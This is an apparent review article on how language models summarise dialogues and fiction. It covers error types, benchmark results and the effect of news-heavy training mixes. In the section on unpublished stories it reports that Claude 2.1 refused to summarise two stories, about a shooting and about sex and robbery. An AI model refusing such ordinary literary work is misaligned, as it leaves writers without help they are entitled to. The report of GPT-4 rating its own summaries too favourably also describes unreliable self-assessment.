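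Tang and colleagues then tested whether software could find the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences that a detector flags and the share of sound sentences that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. On marginal topics, GPT-4 reached 80% for interviews and 90% for meetings, but on main topics it reached only 65% and 68%. AlignScore, a much smaller program built for this purpose, scored 69% on the main topics of interviews, slightly better than GPT-4. The open language models stayed close to 50% on main topics.

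The detectors were better at noticing information that was not in the dialogue, which is common in summaries of marginal topics. Errors in summaries of main topics more often distort something a speaker said, so the summary may still contain all the right names and words. A user who relied on these detectors would miss many errors in the summaries of main topics, which matter most.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

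The fairest comparison with news comes from Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. They had eight models summarise 25 texts of each of six kinds: news, medical papers, government reports, travel bookings, meetings and interviews. They decided which key facts a summary of each kind should include, such as opinions, reports, decisions, proposals and factual information for a meeting. Three crowd workers then checked each sentence for errors and each summary for the key facts, with help from a language model.

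In English, the summaries generally covered a larger share of the key facts for news than for meetings. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the news articles averaged 504 words and 15.7 key facts, and the meetings 547 words and 12.6 key facts. The models wrote shorter summaries of meetings, but only in proportion to the smaller number of facts. The difference also appeared in Chinese translations of the same texts. The evidence is modest, because there were only 25 texts of each kind, and it concerns omissions, not false statements.

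On average across all six kinds of text, the six large language models wrote 84% to 89% of their English sentences without a factual error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and BART reached 78%. The large models included 37% to 55% of the key facts, so by this measure omission was a bigger problem than error.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which might help them follow a tangled conversation. *Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with ordinary models from the same developers. Each cell of the table gives the reasoning model's ROUGE-1 score first and the ordinary model's second.

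| Models | Messenger chats | Everyday spoken dialogues | Chinese customer service | Product meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 / GPT-4o | 45.1 / 47.0 | 38.0 / 40.8 | 51.0 / 53.1 | 29.9 / 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 43.9 / 47.2 | 37.6 / 41.5 | 51.5 / 54.4 | 26.2 / 29.4 |
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-32B | 43.6 / 44.9 | 36.1 / 39.2 | 49.9 / 52.4 | 22.9 / 31.1 |

The ordinary model scored higher than its reasoning counterpart in all twelve comparisons. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make summaries wordier and less consistent with the facts, but ROUGE scores can't establish that the summaries are less consistent. On messenger chats, the reasoning models used more words that did not appear in the dialogue, which may have lowered their scores. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, o1 was only half a point behind GPT-4o on those chats (90.7 against 91.2). Still,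 extra reasoning brought no visible benefit on this task.

The most recent of these studies has the highest error rate. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 typed conversations, each 4 to 20 turns long, between people and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error, and the authors settled disagreements. Seventy per cent of the summaries had at least one error that the authors class as hallucination.

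Ramnath and colleagues define hallucination more broadly than Ferracane and colleagues, who reported 23% for GPT-4, so the difference in results doesn't mean that models have become worse. The broader definition includes putting two turns in the wrong order and adding a reason for a request, such as "probably because they were hungry". Ramnath and colleagues' summaries also ran to as many as nine sentences. Each kind of error typically affected only one sentence, so most of a faulty summary could still be accurate. The study has no news summaries for comparison, and Llama 3.3 was already over a year old when the study appeared.

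### Errors in a summary of one phone call

An invented phone call shows the main kinds of error. A nurse calls a patient and speaks first, and a slash marks a change of speaker:

*Are you still taking the tablets? / I stopped on Sunday. They were making me dizzy. / Have you had any falls? / No. My wife thinks it's my blood pressure. / Well, don't start them again yet. / Should I come in? I could do Thursday. / Thursday's full. Friday at ten? / Yeah, that's fine.*

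| Sentence in a summary | Kind of error | What happened in the call |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse thinks the problem is his blood pressure. | Wrong speaker | The patient reported his wife's opinion. |
| The nurse told him to start the tablets again. | Lost negation | She told him not to. |
| He stopped taking his blood pressure tablets. | Guess stated as fact | Neither of them mentioned what the tablets are for. |
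| He saw the nurse on Friday. | Plan stated as an event | They only arranged to meet. |
| They discussed an appointment on Thursday. | Missed outcome | They agreed on Friday at ten. |

Newer models make these errors in different proportions from older ones. Ferracane and colleagues class lost negations as logical errors, along with wrong verbs and events in the wrong order. Logical errors made up more than half of the errors in BART's summaries and about 17% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca.

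Confusion over who did or said what was about as common in the new models as in the old, but the errors were of a different kind. In BART's summaries, 95% of these errors came from linking a pronoun or noun to the wrong person or thing. In the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, 58% were misattributions, which credit a statement or piece of information to the wrong source. The sentence about the nurse's opinion is an example. It reads naturally, and only someone who checks the call would notice the mistake.

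Guesses stated as fact made up 1% of the errors in BART's summaries, compared with 38% for the two language models. These guesses result from the ability to infer what speakers leave unsaid. That ability is often useful, because speakers leave out what they both already know, and a reader who wasn't there may want it supplied. How much a wrong guess matters depends on the setting. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar is more serious than inferring that two people are related.

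A summary can also report a speaker's claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found this in 21% of their summaries. In their example, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe online, and the summary reports that it began looking, although nothing else in the text shows this. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but not in a conversation between a bank and its client. Tang and colleagues found similar errors in summaries of interviews. One summary stated that a judge had allowed students to graduate, when the ruling only meant that they might.

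The missed outcome is the hardest error to catch by checking facts. The patient and the nurse did discuss Thursday, so the sentence is true, but a patient who relied on it might turn up on the wrong day. Ramnath and colleagues counted a turn as missed if the summary did not mention it, excluding turns that were only greetings. They found missed turns in 30% of summaries, most often from the middle of the conversation. They did not measure how often a missed turn contained a decision.

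### Mistakes in the transcript

A summary of a recorded call can be faithful to the transcript and still be wrong about the call. If speech-recognition software transcribes "Friday at ten" as "Friday at two", a summary may repeat the wrong time. The error checks in the studies above would miss this because they compare summaries with written text, so their error rates exclude mistakes introduced in transcription.

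Speech recognition software can also cause errors that look like the summariser's. It can lose a negation, for example by dropping the "don't" from "don't start them again yet", or misattribute a sentence. *Team MTS @ AutoMin 2021* (Iakovenko, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for a contest on writing meeting minutes. The system avoided misattribution by using a separate audio channel for each speaker. It removed the silences, put the remaining pieces in order and transcribed them without punctuation.

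For the contest, the team used transcripts made by people, so speech recognition errors can't explain the results. The team tried several summarisers, including PEGASUS, the news- and web-trained model from which BRIO was developed. On the 28 test meetings, PEGASUS had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.064, while a simple method that grouped similar phrases and picked one from each group scored 0.180. These scores don't clearly show that a news-trained model fails on speech, because the two were almost level on the ten meetings the team used during development, at 0.20 and 0.21. The team had also removed punctuation and capital letters to imitate the output of speech recognition, which may have put PEGASUS at a disadvantage.

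A researcher can trace the source of an error by giving the same summariser two transcripts of one recording, the raw output of the speech recognition software and a version that a person has corrected. If a mistake repeatedly appears only with the automatic transcript, recognition is the likely cause. A mistake that remains with the corrected transcript comes from the summariser.

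## How well do current models summarise fiction?

GPT-4 had mixed results on fiction in GUMsley, where the test stories were short texts that anyone could download. Other researchers have used harder material, including unpublished stories and whole novels. The best models of early 2024 often wrote good summaries, but many of their summaries contained errors or missed what the story implied. By 2026, the strongest models covered the chapters of a long novel about as fully as a Wikipedia plot summary does. Few tests measure how well models understand what a story implies, so it is less clear whether they have improved as much at that.

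### Unpublished stories

When a model summarises *Pride and Prejudice*, it may draw on the novel, reviews and study guides in its training data. A good summary therefore doesn't show that the model could understand an unfamiliar story. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by recruiting nine skilled writers, who supplied 25 stories they had never put online.

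To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers measured the stories' perplexity for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a score of 1 means it predicts every token with certainty. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* scored 1.3, so the model had almost memorised it. The writers' stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6.

GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B then summarised the stories, the longest just under 9,900 tokens. GPT-4 and Claude could process each story whole, but Llama had to summarise the longer ones in pieces and then summarise those summaries. Each writer rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4. Claude refused to summarise two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, and these are excluded from its averages.

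| Model | Coverage of plot | Faithfulness | Coherence | Analysis of themes | Summaries with top mark for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 44% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.17 | 2.65 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 30% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.40 | 1.92 | 3.08 | 2.76 | 8% |

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that all three models made faithfulness mistakes in over half of their summaries. This counts every summary rated below 4, but a rating of 3 meant that the summary was mostly accurate with some unclear details, so some of these summaries may have contained no outright error. Seven of the writers also marked individual faithfulness errors. They found 16 in GPT-4's summaries (fewer than one per summary), 26 in Claude's and 62 in Llama's. One writer was delighted that a summary included analysis they had not thought of.

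The researchers also asked GPT-4 and Claude to rate the summaries, using the same questions as the writers. Claude gave 85% of them the top mark for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27%. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with theirs (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GPT-4's correlation was better but still weak, at 0.37. It gave 64% of its own summaries the top mark, while the writers gave it to 44%. Anyone who had relied on these models to check the summaries would have thought the summaries much more accurate than they were.

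### New novels

Researchers use recent novels because few novelists will hand over an unpublished one. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read for pleasure novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised 26 of these novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens, almost 30 times the length of the average story in *Reading Subtext*. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and someone who had read the relevant novel checked each claim against the text.

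| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, so it made roughly one false claim in every two summaries and one or two partly correct claims in each. Only five of about 130 summaries had no flawed claims. Readers complained even more often about omissions, noting important ones in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'.

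Kim and colleagues then had models check the claims for seven of the novels. Claude 3 Opus did best when given the whole book, but its F1 score for identifying unfaithful claims was only 0.58.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested comprehension without asking for a summary. Readers of 67 novels, 63 of them new, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims for a test called NoCha. One claim in each pair is true, and the other changes a detail to make it false. A model receives the book and one claim at a time, and scores only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would give 25%.

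The NoCha website gives a pair of claims, one true and one false, about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. They differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She cannot, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A model that has missed this revelation has no good reason to choose one claim over the other.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Human readers agreed with the label on 148 of 152 single claims (97.4%). If those claims made up 76 pairs, the readers got at least 72 pairs (95%) right, so they were still far ahead. The leading models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences of the book could settle and 41.6% on pairs that depended on the whole book, so they had trouble both finding facts and connecting them.

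### Memory and comprehension

Books that were new when a benchmark was built can later enter training data, and the risk of memorisation is greatest with classics. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge claims from the public part of NoCha without access to the books. It got 80.2% right, where guessing would give 50%, and 73.8% when given passages retrieved from the books. They describe the public part as largely conquered. But it consists of classic novels, because Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about new books private, so this result is weak evidence about how well models understand a new novel.

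Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, tried to exclude questions that models could answer from memory. They had a model write questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, using plot descriptions from online encyclopedias and passages from the books. Four leading models then tried to answer without the books, and the team dropped any question that at least one got right. This and other checks reduced 11,584 questions to 1,124. No model tested without the books scored above 11.7% on the remaining questions.

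Given the whole novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 72.1%. The team checked 100 questions by hand and found mistakes in five, so even a perfect reader might score only about 95%. Most models were less accurate on longer books, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady, even on books of over 512,000 tokens.

Newer models do better still when they are given the relevant text. *Narrative World Model* (2026) describes a memory system for writers of long fiction and tests it on 176 questions. Given the chapter that held the answer, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. Given only what the memory system retrieved, they scored 90% and 84%. Opus 4.8 also adjudicated the benchmark, so Gemini's result is the better evidence. For questions like these, finding the right passage is now harder than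 understanding it. These results also count against the idea that models do badly on fiction because they learned mainly from news.

Yu and colleagues' own test is harder. They had models invent earlier experiences for supporting characters in 13 novels, and people who knew the books well labelled 795 of these as consistent with the novel or not. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies a medical text in India, which lays the groundwork for his expertise in toxicology. This is inconsistent because he never shows such expertise in the novel. On a sample of 100, people judged 82% correctly and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69%. When the researchers also checked the reasons behind the answers, 43% to 51% of answers from several of the best systems were right for a valid reason, compared with 79% of the people's.

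But the models did not have the full novels. They worked from memory, from about 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages or, in one case, from web searches, while the people judged books they already knew. The test doesn't measure how Gemini 2.5 Pro would do with the complete text, though the model used complete texts well in *SagaScale*.

### Which chapters a summary covers

A model that answers questions correctly may still summarise badly, because a summariser also has to decide what matters. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice by comparing Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels with summaries by nine models. Each model summarised each novel four times, with either the full text or only the title and author, and with or without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries.

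The researchers then used another model, GPT-OSS 120b, to match each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. The matches show how many of the summary's sentences cover each part of the novel. On four novels that two experts had matched by hand, GPT-OSS had an F1 score of 80 out of 100, so small differences between summaries may be due to matching errors.

The table shows averages across the four versions. An order score of 1 means a summary follows the chapter order exactly. Average position runs from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end.

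| Summary by | Length (tokens) | Chapters skipped | Sentences matching no chapter | Order | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 990 | 22% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 451 | 29% | 4% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35b) | 506 | 36% | 15% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27b) | 469 | 38% | 16% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
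| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 591 | 45% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Scout (17b) | 1,257 | 35% | 17% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GLM 4 (9b) | 332 | 44% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7b) | 225 | 43% | 19% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the Wikipedia writers, partly because it wrote more. Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped only slightly more than they did, and its summaries were 30% shorter. Both models achieved these results even though they were given only the title and author for half of their summaries. Their wording overlapped very little with Wikipedia's, so they were not simply reciting it.

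Across all nine models, summaries skipped 27% of chapters when the model had the text and 42% when it didn't. With the text, 5% to 7% of sentences matched no chapter, compared with almost a quarter without it. The smaller models had often invented these sentences, whereas unmatched sentences in the Wikipedia summaries often gave background, such as the year the novel is set. These figures measure coverage rather than faithfulness, because a sentence that matches a chapter can still be wrong about it.

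Models differ most clearly from people in how they treat endings. Sentences in the Wikipedia summaries are spread fairly evenly across the novel, with slightly more about the beginning, middle and end. Most of the models showed the opposite of lead bias, devoting noticeably more sentences to the last part of the novel, especially when they had the full text. GPT 5.4's average position of 0.57 is only 0.03 later than Wikipedia's, about one chapter in a novel of average length (32 chapters), but its coverage peaks sharply at the very end, which the average doesn't show. Llama 4 Scout was the exception, with more sentences about beginnings. Kim and colleagues had seen the same tendency towards endings two years earlier, when readers complained that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries dwelt too much on the ending.

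Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause in the attention weights of Qwen 3.5 (9b), which determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. The summary sentence described the chapter with the most weight in 86% to 95% of cases for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but in only 25% to 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. This suggests that the model often fails to attend to the right chapter of a long book. But the test covered one small model and four novels, and it doesn't explain why the final chapters get extra space. That extra space may not be a fault, since most plots are resolved at the end.

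### Length, inference, time order and emphasis

An invented story shows how a summary can fail in different ways:

*My brother and I have always been close. I drove him to the station this morning, and he was too tired to talk. Mrs Hale from next door came too. Last spring, when he first mentioned the job in Oslo, I put his passport somewhere safe. He and Mrs Hale spent a whole weekend looking for it. I made them sandwiches. By the time it turned up, the job had gone to someone else, which was for the best. Now there is another job. On the platform he hugged Mrs Hale and shook my hand. I stopped for milk on the way home and bought two pints, out of habit.*

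A reader has to infer that the narrator hid the passport to keep the brother at home, and that the brother seems to have guessed. The summary "Two close siblings part at a station" would miss this because it relies on the narrator's account of the relationship.

In one story that Subbiah and colleagues tested, the narrator says that his new girlfriend is just like him. GPT-4 reported that the two share a desire for a simple life, although he has told the reader only that she loves travelling. In another story, the words "The cold settled into me" mean that the narrator dies on a mountain, but one summary said the narrator decided to stay at the summit. All three models had lower average scores on the ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other 15. The difference was small for GPT-4 (3.28 against 3.45) and larger for Claude (2.89 against 3.29), but with so few stories the differences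 could be due to chance.

A model may also be able to detect a hidden meaning that it leaves out of an ordinary summary. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), six models interpreted invented stories that allude to historical events. Their success depended strongly on the framing of the task, including whether they were told to look for historical connections. Asking a model to consider what the narrator is hiding might likewise improve its summary of the passport story.

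It is hard to say how often the models of 2026 accept an unreliable narrator's account as true. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a review which found that the 78 benchmarks it examined hardly test perspective or how a story reveals information.

The summary "He leaves for the station, but his passport is missing and he loses the job" puts last spring's events after this morning's. Flashbacks alone did not cause trouble in *Reading Subtext*, where GPT-4 and Claude both scored slightly higher on the seven stories with a scrambled timeline than on the linear ones. With whole novels, however, readers in *FABLES* complained about chronology in a third of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's. The summarising method may be partly responsible. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which read at least 100,000 tokens at a time, received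 fewer such complaints than the three models that read 2,048 tokens at a time and then merged their summaries.

In *Attention Flows*, only two of the models given the full text, Qwen 2.5 and GLM 4, consistently followed the sequence of chapters less closely than Wikipedia did. That is encouraging, but chapter order can differ from the order of events, so a summary that follows the passport story sentence by sentence could still wrongly put the lost job after the trip to the station.

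The summary "The narrator sees a brother off at a station and buys too much milk on the way home" is accurate and in the right order, but its emphasis is wrong because it leaves out the passport, which explains the handshake. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods* reports that, in another study, summaries written by models had over 50% more plot holes than the original stories. Omissions like this one may be the reason, but the study compared the summaries with the originals and not with summaries by people, so some of the increase may come from shortening.

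Length makes the other failures more likely. If the narrator hid the passport in chapter 2 and the brother shook hands in chapter 30, a summariser would have to connect two details that are hundreds of pages apart. In *Reading Subtext*, GPT-4 and Claude summarised the longest stories about as well as the shortest, but the difference in length was only a few thousand tokens. The best results from 2026 show that some models can find and use a detail anywhere in a novel, but those tests mostly use direct questions about the detail. A model summarising the novel has to recognise that the passport matters without being asked about it.

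## How does the training mix affect what a model does well?

BRIO and BART had learned from a lot of news before anyone trained them to summarise. News makes up a smaller share of the training data for general-purpose models, but their web text contains very little transcribed speech. Experiments that change the training mix show that it affects what a model does well, but most of the measured effects are small, and none of the experiments tested summaries of conversation.

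### News in PEGASUS and BART

The BRIO model that Liu and Zeldes tested started from PEGASUS, which Liu and colleagues chose because it scored higher than BART on XSum.

In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used two collections of text. HugeNews holds 1.5 billion articles (3.8 terabytes) from news and news-like websites, ranging from major publishers to blogs and high-school newspapers. C4 holds 350 million web pages of all kinds (750 gigabytes).

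PEGASUS's pretraining method resembles summarisation. A program scores each sentence in a document by the words it shares with the rest, then removes the highest-scoring sentences. The model has to write the missing sentences from what is left. In the invented report about Harwick Library, the first sentence shares the most words with the other two, so the model would have to reconstruct the flood from the librarian's discovery and the closure. Pretraining on HugeNews therefore trained PEGASUS on a vast scale to do something close to news summarisation, before it was trained on any BBC introductions.

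Zhang and colleagues trained versions of PEGASUS on web text alone, on news alone and on both. The combined version drew on the two collections in proportion to their number of documents, so about four in five of its documents came from the news collection, HugeNews. After fine-tuning on XSum, the web-only version had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.2, the news-only version 47.2 and the combined version 47.6. Liu and colleagues measured 47.5 for the PEGASUS model they compared with BRIO, so BRIO almost certainly started from a version trained mostly on news.

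Just under half of BART's pretraining data was news. *BART* (2019) lists 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, the same data used for the earlier model RoBERTa. *RoBERTa* (2019) puts the news portion at 76 gigabytes, or 63 million English articles published between 2016 and 2019.

### The mixes of general-purpose models

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) lists the training data for a set of general-purpose models. The data includes the same 76 gigabytes of news as BART's, but the whole collection is almost three times as large.

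| Kind of text | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that resemble Wikipedia in style | 292 | 64% |
| News articles | 76 | 17% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 38 | 8% |
| Web pages in a "story-like" style | 31 | 7% |
| Wikipedia | 12 | 3% |
| Unpublished books | 4 | 1% |

The true share of news is probably higher than 17%, because the web pages must include some news too. None of the six collections is devoted to conversation. The Reddit row covers pages that Reddit users linked to, not what they wrote to each other. A filter chose the "story-like" pages for their resemblance to Winograd schemas, which are one- or two-sentence puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, so those pages are not necessarily fiction.

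OpenAI published the training mix for GPT-3 in 2020. About 60% was filtered web text, 22% came from pages linked from Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. The Pile, a dataset from the same year, includes scientific papers and computer code as well as books and web pages. Lin and Zeldes cited it to explain GPT-4's results on fiction.

The developers of the leading closed models still do not publish their training mixes, but more is known about open models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent recipes increase the share of mathematics and code in the later stages of pretraining. Because the mix changes during training, a single set of percentages can be misleading for a new model.

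### How much speech is there on the web?

Since web pages make up most of these mixes, the share of conversation depends largely on what the web contains. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, built a collection called HPLT v2 from 4.5 petabytes of archived web data. They also used a program to label the register of each document. *Register Always Matters* gives the approximate number of English tokens under each label, including these:

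| Label | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 781 |
| News | 404 |
| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Spoken (interviews and speeches) | 32 |

A document can have several labels, so the figures overlap. Still, there are almost 13 tokens of news for every token of spoken text. Most of the spoken text is probably more formal than a chat between friends, since the label mainly covers interviews and speeches. Fiction has no separate count.

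The labels are also imperfect. The labelling program's average F1 score was 77% on the five languages used to train it. But the hand-labelled web pages that Repo and colleagues studied also contained little speech.

Cleaning can remove some of the conversation in web text. When Burchell and colleagues extracted text from web pages, they left out readers' comments. For the cleaned version of the collection, they also discarded documents under 500 characters and those whose segments averaged fewer than five words. The invented conversation about the library averages just under six words per turn, so a longer conversation with slightly shorter turns could fail the second test. These rules are sensible ways to remove menus and other unwanted text, but short turns are normal in conversation.

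A small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. Spoken text is a low percentage of the English text in HPLT v2, but a model trained on all of that English text would receive almost as much spoken text as BART received text of every kind. This comparison assumes that BART's 160 gigabytes come to about 40 billion tokens, based on the ratio of tokens to gigabytes in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*.

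### Pretraining on news compared with web pages

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the kind of pretraining text matters. They pretrained one copy of a small PEGASUS model on C4 and another on HugeNews, then fine-tuned both on the same summarisation datasets. Later they repeated this with a model two and a half times as large. The Reddit dataset contains informal personal stories, each summarised by the person who posted it. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

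| Model and pretraining text | XSum (news) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | WikiHow (instructions) | Reddit (personal stories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no pretraining | 30.8 | 38.3 | 32.5 | 15.9 |
| Small, web pages | 39.8 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 24.4 |
| Small, news | 41.6 | 42.3 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| Large, web pages | 45.2 | 43.9 | 43.1 | 26.5 |
| Large, news | 47.2 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 26.6 |

Models pretrained on news were better at summarising news, and models pretrained on web text were better at summarising instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining transfers better when its subject matter is closer to the final task. The differences on XSum (news) and WikiHow (instructions) remained after fine-tuning on well over 100,000 examples of each, and they were just as big in the larger model.

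The amount of text doesn't explain the small models' results. Each trained for 500,000 steps with 256 examples per step, or about 128 million examples. Neither model finished its collection, so HugeNews's larger size gave no advantage.

The result for XSum may have another cause. HugeNews covers 2013 to 2019 and the BBC articles in XSum date from 2010 to 2017, so HugeNews could include some of the test articles, along with the introductory sentences that serve as their reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues checked C4 for this kind of overlap and found close matches for 15% to 20% of the XSum test summaries, though removing these examples hardly changed the scores. They do not report the same check for HugeNews, where the overlap could well be greater. WikiHow had little overlap with C4, so its result is better evidence that the kind of text matters.

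On the Reddit stories, the closest of the four datasets to conversation and fiction, the choice of pretraining text made almost no difference. The small model scored a quarter of a point higher with web pretraining, and the large model scored a tenth of a point higher with news pretraining. Pretraining on either collection raised the small model's score by more than 8 points. Evidently the model could learn most of what it needed for these stories from news.

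The largest difference between the two collections, 2 points, is small beside BRIO's 16-point drop from news to conversation. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on examples of every genre they tested, while BRIO had been fine-tuned only on BBC summaries at that point. Still, a model pretrained on news can do nearly as well on other genres as its web-trained counterpart once it is fine-tuned on suitable examples. This fits BRIO's improvement after fine-tuning on just 165 documents. BRIO's trouble with conversation probably comes more from its final training on BBC summaries than from the news in its pretraining.

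### How many examples does a news-trained model need?

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the large news-trained PEGASUS on small numbers of examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | XSum | WikiHow | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 39.1 | 25.2 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 41.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 |
| All | 47.2 | 41.4 | 26.6 |

With 100 examples, the model reached 83% of its final score on XSum but only about 60% on the other two datasets. With 1,000 examples, it reached at least 83% on all three.

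Crowd workers' ratings show the same pattern. After the model had trained on 100 examples, they rated its XSum summaries 3.2 out of 5 on average, the same as the human-written ones. They rated its Reddit summaries 2.1, compared with 3.3 for the human ones. Many of the human XSum summaries contain unsupported details, so they are a low standard to match, but the model's difficulty with Reddit is still clear.

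These results suggest that pretraining on news helped the model learn news summarisation faster, but they don't prove it, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this test with the web-trained model. The model may instead have learned faster because a one-sentence BBC introduction is an easier format to learn than a Reddit user's summary of their own story.

The version of PEGASUS trained on both collections scored higher on WikiHow (46.4) and Reddit (28.0) than the versions trained on only one. It also trained for three times as many steps and could recognise line breaks, which the earlier versions could not, so the mix may not explain the higher scores. Still, most of its training documents were news, and this did not prevent it from doing well on other genres.

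### Models trained on one register

*Register Always Matters* reports a broader comparison of models that each trained on one register, or kind of text, from the English part of HPLT v2. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. There was too little spoken text to reach that total, so the model for that register went through the same text about three times.

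The researchers then gave the models nine multiple-choice tests. Some cover school science and general knowledge, and others test common sense about objects or people. Among the models trained on one main register or subregister, those trained on descriptions and how-to guides did best on average. The opinion model, trained on texts such as reviews and opinion blogs, came next. The models trained on discussion forums, spoken text and news scored clearly lower. Only the models trained on song lyrics and poems, on machine translations and on advertising did poorly on every test.

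A sample of the whole crawl worked better than any single main register. The best results came from mixtures of how-to guides, descriptions and opinion, which also outperformed FineWeb, a popular collection of web text. Variety seems to have helped even within storytelling. The "narrative" register includes both news and blogs and, judging by the token counts, is about three-quarters news, yet the model trained on it did much better than the one trained on news alone.

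The average score fell when the researchers added discussion forums to the best mixtures, and it was also low when they added spoken text. Conversation may not itself be harmful, because the total stayed at 100 billion tokens and each addition left less room for other text. How-to text, including documents that both instruct and describe, made up half of the training data in the best mixture but only two-sevenths in the mixture with discussion and speech. The researchers acknowledge that the loss of this more useful text could explain the lower scores.

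The tests also don't measure how well these models handle conversation, since none required a model to follow several speakers or write a summary. A model trained on speech might do badly on science questions but be better at working out from the library conversation who had warned whom. Similarly, the researchers say the lyrics model's poor results were predictable because none of the tests measures poetic ability.

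The average also hides some relevant differences between tests. Spoken text helped on a test of everyday knowledge. Models trained on opinion and narrative did well on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, a skill needed for summarising conversation. The narrative model also did well on a test about social situations, but the ranking on that test is weak evidence because hardly any model improved on it during training, and the largest gain was about 3 percentage points.

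A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on mixes with different amounts of conversation, then compare their summaries of the same conversations. At least one version of the test would need to keep the amount of other text constant, to separate the benefit of adding conversation from the harm of removing other text. Neither this study nor the PEGASUS experiment ran such a test.

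### Adding newspapers and books

News had a much better effect in a Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose work helps to train language models, and the National Library of Norway had digitised most of the country's books and newspapers. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a base collection of 40 billion words, which included web pages, government reports, code and out-of-copyright books. They then trained copies of the model further on different kinds of copyrighted text and tested them on 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as translation, summarisation and reading comprehension.

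| Text used for further training | Billions of words | Average change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.4% |

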